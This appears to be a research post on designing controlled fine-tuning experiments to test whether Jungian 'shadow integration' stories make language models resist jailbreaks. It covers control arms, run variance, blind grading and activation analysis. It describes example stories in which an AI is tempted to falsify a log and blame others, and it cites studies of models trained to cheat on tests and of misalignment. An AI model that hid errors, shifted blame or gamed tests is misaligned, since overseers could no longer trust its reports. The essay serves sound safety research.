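The table shows which controls the main experiments used. Neutral text is about an unrelated subject. Opposite content covers the same subject but reverses the behaviour. Matched-topic text covers the same subject and leaves out only the ingredient being tested. For a Jungian dataset, that would be stories about kind AIs without the Jungian ideas.

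| Experiment | No extra data | Neutral text | Opposite content | Matched topic | Ablation | Repeated runs | Held-out tests | Independent grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Guzman, Jungian stories | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| Kutasov and colleagues, mental-health stories | Yes | No | No | No | Only of other data | Not reported | Yes | Automated |
| Lulla and colleagues, Dark Triad items | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Seven different models | Yes | Fixed answers |
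| *Alignment Pretraining*, good and bad AIs | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly | Fixed answers |
| OpenAI, good and bad AIs | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Automated |
| *Story Imprinting*, habits and preferences | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Four | Yes | Automated |
| Baines and colleagues, charter or profit | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Rarely | Partly | Fixed answers |

Nearly all of these experiments compare the trained model with one that had no extra training. This is the simplest comparison, and it supports only the training claim. None of the three psychological experiments, shown in the top rows, included neutral or matched-topic text. Lulla and colleagues came closest, because they reversed the answers but kept the statements and format the same.

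The other experiments have better controls partly because a good AI has an obvious opposite. Shadow integration has no single obvious opposite, because an AI that denies its dark side and an AI that gives in to it would both qualify.

Few experiments repeat their training runs, whether or not they involve psychology. The error bars in *Alignment Pretraining* come from asking one model the same questions in eight formats, so they don't include variation between training runs.

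### Eight versions of the training data

The experiment below would test whether stories of shadow integration make a model resist jailbreaks. It has eight arms, which all start from the same model and end with the same short round of training on ordinary chats. The example story is about an AI that runs a ferry timetable, makes an error that strands some passengers, and could alter the log to hide it.

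| Arm | Training data | The ferry story |
|---|---|---|
| A | No extra data | None |
| B | Neutral stories | A captain replaces a worn mooring rope before a storm |
| C | Stories of kind AIs without the theory | The AI thinks about the stranded passengers and reports its error |
| D | Stories of shadow integration | The AI wants to hide the error and blames the harbour office, then recognises the dishonesty as its own shadow and reports the error |
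| E | The stories from D with the stages shuffled | As in D |
| F | The plots from D without Jungian vocabulary | As in D, but the AI finds "a side of itself it had not wanted to see" |
| G | Essays explaining Jung's theory | An essay argues that an AI can control its shadow once it has faced it |
| H | Stories from a rival theory | The AI notices the thought that one mistake makes it worthless, checks it against the facts and reports the error |

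The rival theory in H is the one behind cognitive behavioural therapy. It is a suitable rival because therapists take it seriously and it does not assume a hidden dark side.

Arm E makes sense only if the stories in D have stages. The researcher could write each story as three episodes, in which the AI blames somebody else, recognises the fault as its own, and later controls it. D would then present all the first episodes, then all the second, then all the third. Because D would end with the AI's best behaviour, it could outperform a fully shuffled version through recency alone. To prevent this, the researcher can keep the third episodes last in both arms and shuffle only the first two stages in E.

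Each difference between two arms estimates a different quantity. The example column uses invented defence rates of 40% for A, 43% for B, 61% for C, 66% for D, 65% for E, 66% for F, 52% for G and 67% for H.

| Contrast | What it estimates | Example, in points |
|---|---|---|
| B − A | Training on stories of any kind | 3 |
| C − B | Stories about ethical AIs instead of neutral ones | 18 |
| D − C | The Jungian framework | 5 |
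| D − E | The order of its stages | 1 |
| D − F | Its vocabulary | 0 |
| D − G | Showing the theory in stories instead of explaining it | 14 |
| D − H | Jung's theory instead of a rival | −1 |

The first three rows add up to the whole improvement over the untrained model:

D − A = (B − A) + (C − B) + (D − C) = 3 + 18 + 5 = 26

The remaining rows help explain the 5 points in D − C. In this example, the order accounts for 1 point and the vocabulary for none. Stories based on cognitive therapy do just as well as Jungian ones, so a believable inner struggle may help a little even if it isn't based on Jung's theory.

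*Is Suppressing AI Anti-Patterns Making Them More Dangerous?*, the LessWrong proposal for first-person accounts of temptation, holds that only the structure of Jung's idea has to transfer, so arm F should do as well as arm D. If D did clearly better, that would suggest the model was using what it had learned about Jung in pretraining, prompted by the word "shadow".

A poor result for the essays in arm G could mean that models learn less from explanations than from examples, whatever the theory. When Baines and colleagues replaced every demonstration of two charter rules in their documents with the same number of tokens describing the rules, both models they tested benefited less from the documents. G is more useful in comparison with A. If the essays alone raise the defence rate, the model may be acting on their claim that AIs with an integrated shadow are trustworthy.

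D − C is also ambiguous. The AI in D feels a harmful impulse and the AI in C doesn't, so D exposes the model to more harmful reasoning. A Jungian may count the impulse as part of the theory, but an engineer could include a temptation without drawing on Jung. If D beats C, the test suggested earlier can separate the effect of this exposure from the effect of the AI catching the impulse in itself, by adding stories in which an AI catches it in another AI instead.

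### Making the arms comparable

Subtracting one arm's result from another's isolates the effect of the framework only if the arms differ in nothing else. Two recent methods for writing stories make this easier. In *From Stories to Features* (2026), a language model writes a shared setup for each pair of stories, then writes both stories from it, keeping everything except the target concept constant. The method produced pairs for 1,036 concepts, and a person had to write only one sentence of guidance for each concept.

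*Story Imprinting* separates dialogue from narration. Applied to the ferry story, one model would write the AI's words and actions once, and the researcher would then ask for four narrations of them, for C, D, F and H. The AI would report its error in the same words every time, and only its inner life would differ. The number of refusals would also stay the same, which would otherwise be hard to arrange. The method puts the Jungian side at a disadvantage, because an AI that projects its faults ought to accuse somebody aloud, and here it could do so only in its thoughts.

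*Story Imprinting* also used two judge models to throw out any story whose narration stated the helper's preference openly. A similar filter could remove Jungian ideas from C and Jungian words from F.

The arms need equal numbers of tokens and training steps, not just equal numbers of stories, because an inner struggle takes longer to narrate than a quick decision. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that misalignment caused by narrow fine-tuning was more brittle than earlier work suggested, and that some of it might come from surface properties of the data. It recommends that later studies control for response length.

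The same model should write the training data for every arm of the experiment. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned a small Llama model on everyday questions with answers that taught nothing about safety. The model then complied with many more harmful requests if people had written the answers, but with far fewer if it had written them itself. If Claude wrote the Jungian stories and a cheaper model wrote the plain ones, the two arms could differ simply because different models wrote them.

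Editing is the easiest way to spoil the comparison without noticing, because a researcher who likes Jung may edit the shadow stories more carefully. In Anthropic's advice data, the final rewrite mattered more than the other step tested. Suppose better editing adds 6 points to D's score, and D beats C by 5. The framework would then have lowered the score by 1 point, but the researcher would report that it had helped.

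To guard against this, the researcher can set the number of drafts in advance and have the same person or model edit all the arms. Readers who don't know the purpose of the experiment can then pick the better-written story from each pair of framework and plain stories. If they choose the framework story in 80% of the pairs, the plain stories need more work.

The AI should have the same name in every arm's training data and a different name in the tests. A name that appeared only in the framework arm, like "Aligned AI" in de Guzman's prompts, could prompt that arm's model to behave as trained and put the other arms at a disadvantage.

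The stories in one arm may also resemble the test more closely than those in another. A commenter on the forum post about *Alignment Pretraining* suspected that much of the effect came from how closely its documents resembled its test questions, since more general stories about good AIs had worked less well. A researcher can check for this by using an embedding model to find the most similar test prompt for each story, then comparing the average similarity across arms. Stories about temptation will probably be closer to a jailbreak prompt than stories about ferries, so the plain AI stories should include some hostile users too.

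A side experiment could also check directly whether the model identifies equally with the AI in each arm. The researcher could borrow an odd habit from *Story Imprinting*, such as talking about bees when somebody says not to do something, and give it to the AI in both C and D. If the trained models mention bees equally often, neither AI was the more influential character. If the model trained on D does so much more often, part of D's lead over C may come from the model identifying more with D's AI, for instance because that AI sounds more thoughtful.

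### How many training runs

The formula for the size of a psychotherapy trial also gives the number of training runs for each arm. Written out in full, it is:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ.

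If σ is 8 percentage points, detecting a 10-point effect requires 2 × 7.84 × 64 / 100 = 10.04 runs per arm, rounded up to 11. A 16.8-point effect, the size of the drop from version 3 to version 7 in de Guzman's BetterDAN test, would require about 4 runs per arm. The framework's 5-point effect in the example above would require 41 runs per arm, or 328 across all eight arms.

Few researchers measure σ, but several recent papers contain enough information to estimate it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes five runs of the same synthetic document fine-tuning experiment, the method closest to the one here. The rate of the trained behaviour ranged from 82% to 86%. Any two of the five runs shared more than 80% of their documents, so results from fully independent datasets would probably vary more.

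Fraser and colleagues trained five copies of each model with different random seeds. In the most extreme case, two copies trained on the same data complied with 73% and 82% of harmful requests.

The largest study of this kind is by Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They took models with a billion weights from an earlier project, which had pretrained three on each of 25 datasets. They made two versions of each model by running the same safety training in different orders, for a total of 150 models. They then collected 20 replies from each model to 3,212 jailbreak prompts. A model's non-refusal rate typically differed from its dataset's average by 3.44 points. When they ranked two datasets using one model from each, 23.4% of the rankings were the reverse of the ranking based on all the models.

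The next table adds the runs of Jose and Stastny, who taught models to cheat on programming tests. For the studies with a lowest and highest run, σ is the range divided by 2.33 for five runs or 2.06 for four, which is how many standard deviations typically separate the extremes of that many normally distributed results.

| Repeated training | Lowest and highest run | Rough σ | Runs per arm to detect 10 points |
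|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* | 82% and 86% | 1.7 | 1 |
| Chang and colleagues | Not needed | 3.4 | 2 |
| Fraser and colleagues, most extreme case | 73% and 82% | 3.9 | 3 |
| Jose and Stastny, cheating models | 0.25 and 0.36 | 4.7 | 4 |
| Jose and Stastny, cheating models that first read documents approving of it | 0.37 and 0.55 | 8.7 | 12 |

The formula gives 1 in the first row, but measuring variation takes at least two runs. Eight points is a cautious figure for planning because it is near the top of these estimates. The estimate from Chang and colleagues is probably too high for an experiment that starts every arm from one pretrained model, because about three fifths of that variation came from the pretraining runs. The largest estimate comes from models that were trained on the documents and then went through reinforcement learning.

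These figures don't show whether version 7 was an unlucky run. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the drop of 16.8 points if GPT-2 XL varies by 2 to 4 points, but it easily explains the drop if the model varies by 9.

Collecting more replies from each model is a poor substitute for more runs. With m replies per run and a defence rate p, the standard error of an arm's average is:

√((σ² + p(1 − p)/m) / n)

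With σ at 8 points and p at 60%, this gives 8.7 points for one run with 200 replies, 8.1 for one run with 2,000 replies, and 4.4 for four runs with 200 replies each. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a team that had been comparing training recipes as if a repeat would always give the same score. When they repeated one recipe with new seeds, the variation between runs was about twice the sampling variation.

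Single measures can vary even more than averages do. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports that some cognitive biases nearly vanished in models trained with one seed and were much stronger with another. Averaging over three seeds restored a stable pattern.

Jose and Stastny show how to test a difference with so few runs. They had four runs in one arm and five in the other, and every score in the first arm was higher than every score in the second. There are 126 ways to divide nine scores into groups of four and five, and only one puts the four highest in the group of four, so the probability of this result by chance is 1/126, or 0.008. Every comparison de Guzman made between his versions had one run in each arm, which leaves only two ways to divide the scores, so the probability can never be lower than one half.

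Pairing can reduce the number of runs. For each run, the researcher draws a new sample of plots, uses it in every arm, and compares the arms within that sample. If paired runs correlate at 0.5, about 6 pairs can detect an effect that would otherwise take 11 runs per arm. *Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?* (2026) gives an example from a distant field. One kind of training lowered accuracy by 0.445 points, only a third of the standard deviation between runs. The effect was still distinguishable from zero because the paired differences varied so little across ten splits of the data.

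Giving two runs the same random seed may help much less. Chang and colleagues found that pretraining runs that shared only their starting weights, or only their data order, agreed no more on which jailbreaks worked than runs that shared neither.

### Grading, predictions and other models

De Guzman graded his own models' replies. Chang and colleagues also labelled replies themselves, but the two who labelled 1,200 replies didn't know which model had written each one or how the other had labelled it. They agreed fairly well (a kappa of 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and resolved their disagreements before comparing their labels with the software's.

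Their checks also found a large error in the software. Its labels showed the models failing to refuse 52.8% of the time, but the figure fell to 27.8% after a correction based on human labels. An error that large does little harm to a comparison if it affects all the arms equally, but here it might not. A grader could read "I recognise my shadow" as an admission of bad intent or as a sign of maturity. The phrase also reveals which arm the model came from, so grading isn't blind unless the Jungian vocabulary is first removed from the replies. Tests of what the model does, such as whether it sends an email or alters a log, avoid most of this problem.

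A single defence rate is also not enough to compare the arms. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured several behaviours in eight open models after fine-tuning on thirteen datasets, and found that different behaviours changed by different amounts. The models' answers also became less coherent. The researcher should therefore record how often each arm gives a useful answer to a harmless question. Otherwise, a model that thanks every user but gives no useful answers could score best.

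The researcher should write down the main prediction before training starts. The design has seven contrasts, and if each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 30% (1 − 0.95⁷, treating the contrasts as independent). A sensible choice for the main result is D − C on one held-out test, with the rest labelled exploratory. Chang and colleagues likewise fixed each prediction and the rule for interpreting it before the experiment.

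*Repression-Induced Fragmentation in LLMs*, another Jungian proposal on LessWrong, is better than most such proposals because it lists results that would count against it. One is that suppression "consistently outperforms" integration in large ablations. This condition is too demanding, because a tie should also count against a theory that promises an improvement. Another is that researchers find no lasting "shadow-like structures" inside the models, which means little until someone defines what such a structure looks like.

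A better prediction would be that D beats C by at least 10 points. The framework claim would then fail for this model and test if the experiment ruled out a lead that large. With 11 runs per arm and a standard deviation of 8 points, a tie would have a margin of error of about 7 points either way, which would rule out a 10-point benefit but not a 5-point one.

Any result would then need to be repeated on other models. In Chang and colleagues' study, the attack that worked best on one model was still the best after a second round of safety training in 67% of cases, but in only 27% on a model from another pretraining run with the same data. De Guzman's results come from one pretrained GPT-2 XL and a few prompts, so they may be due more to that model than to the stories it was trained on. A larger model may not behave like a smaller one, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* found no clear relation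 between model size and susceptibility. The 75 base models that Chang and colleagues started from are public, so an experiment could be repeated across pretraining runs without pretraining new models.

### What to look for inside the models

Internal activations could help to explain a difference between D and C once the behavioural tests have established one. The method in *From Stories to Features* takes the average activations over stories with a concept and subtracts the average over their matched partners. For the central idea in shadow integration, this would be:

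v = average(h | the AI recognises the impulse as its own) − average(h | the AI recognises it in another AI)

Here h is the model's activations as it reads a story. The researcher can then measure how strongly each trained model activates the direction v during a jailbreak. If the Jungian account is right, D should activate v more strongly than C does, and removing v from D should bring its defence rate down to C's. Removing a random direction of the same size should lower the rate much less.

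The researcher has to find v separately in each trained model. Li and colleagues saw misalignment rise when they removed a "misalignment direction" taken from another version of the same model. Internal changes may also have no clear connection with behaviour. *An Emergent Mirage* tracked several internal measures during training, and they did not reliably change when the model became misaligned.

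This evidence can't replace arms C, F and H. If D activates v more, the model learned something from the stories about admitting to an impulse, but it might learn the same thing from stories based on cognitive therapy.

### The cheapest design worth running

Small teams can object that nobody will pay for this many runs. Eight arms with 11 runs each make 88 runs, of which 77 require training, since arm A needs none. Each model in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 hours on a top-end GPU, so training 77 of them would take more than 1.5 million GPU-hours. Baines and colleagues ran most of their conditions once because of the cost, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* gives the same reason for training each of its 104 combinations of model and dataset once.

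The objection is decisive for pretraining but much weaker for fine-tuning, where every arm can start from the same existing model. Those 104 runs were reasonably spent comparing many models and datasets, but they show that an experiment of this size is feasible. The same number would have been enough for eight arms with 13 runs each on one model.

A team with much less money can begin with C and D. The untrained model only needs to be tested, and its results show whether there is an improvement to explain. B can wait because it provides no evidence about the framework. The team can do five short fine-tuning runs each of C and D on an open model with a few billion weights. These ten runs can detect a difference of about 14 points if σ is 8, or about 7 points if σ is 4. The team can make an early estimate of σ from the first few runs of C and add more runs if the results vary more than expected.

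If D does not beat C, the team can publish the difference with its margin of error and stop, because the theory's order and vocabulary hardly matter if the whole theory adds nothing. With σ at 8 and five runs per arm, a tie would still be consistent with a benefit of up to about 12 points, so the team shouldn't conclude that Jung's theory is useless. If D does beat C, F and H are the next arms to run, to test whether the benefit depends on Jung's vocabulary and whether it depends on his theory in particular.

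A first run of arm C is usually more useful than another run of the framework arm. De Guzman trained at least 20 versions of his method, judging by the numbering of his collections. He would have learned more about the effect of the shadow from half as many runs, divided between shadow stories and plain ones.

### A theory as a source of ideas

Another fair objection is that the cause doesn't matter. If Jung helps somebody write stories that make models safer, the theory is useful, even if somebody who had never heard of him could have written the same stories. Writers need varied situations and believable motives, and the instruction "write about an AI that behaves well" may produce the same dull story 10,000 times. Jung's account of projection suggests plots that an engineer might not think of.

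The claim that Jung's theory helps writers produce better stories is different from the framework claim and needs a different experiment. The researcher would give half the writers a summary of the theory and the other half an equally long brief about honest AIs, with the same amount of time and the same tools. The researcher would then train a separate model on each writer's dataset. The researcher should not match the stories for quality or variety, since the theory is supposed to improve them. The sample size is the number of writers, because ten models trained on one writer's stories reveal little about how the theory affects writers in general.

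Language models can write the datasets cheaply, so a researcher could write ten Jungian briefs and ten plain ones, have one model produce a dataset from each, and compare the models trained on the two groups of datasets. If the Jungian briefs led to better models, developers could keep using them even if carefully matched plain stories later did just as well.

A developer can often use a dataset without knowing why it works. If 12,000 stories about an AI with good mental health reduce blackmail, cost little to produce and cause no bad side effects in broad tests, the developer has no reason to wait for arm C to be run before using them.

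The cause of the resistance to jailbreaks matters when someone wants to change the training method or rely on the explanation. A developer who wants to halve the dataset has to know which half to keep. One who wants to pay Jungian analysts to write the next dataset should know whether their knowledge adds anything. De Guzman's method also includes 500 stories about an AI that turns evil. If these stories cause the resistance, removing them would make the model less safe. If the question-and-answer sets cause it, keeping the stories is a risk with no benefit.

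*The Question That Changes Everything*, the retelling of the version 7 experiment on de Guzman's website, already draws practical lessons from its explanation, namely that early exposure to the shadow produces stronger alignment and that "foundations have to be laid first." A developer who accepted these lessons would put stories about evil AIs at the start of a much larger model's training, based on one reordered run of GPT-2 XL.

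Knowing why a model resists attacks matters most when a developer expects protection in situations that nobody has tested. Two models could have the same defence rate on every existing jailbreak, one because it had learned to recognise harmful impulses in itself and the other because it had learned to refuse strange questions politely. The first might resist an entirely new kind of attack even if the second did not.
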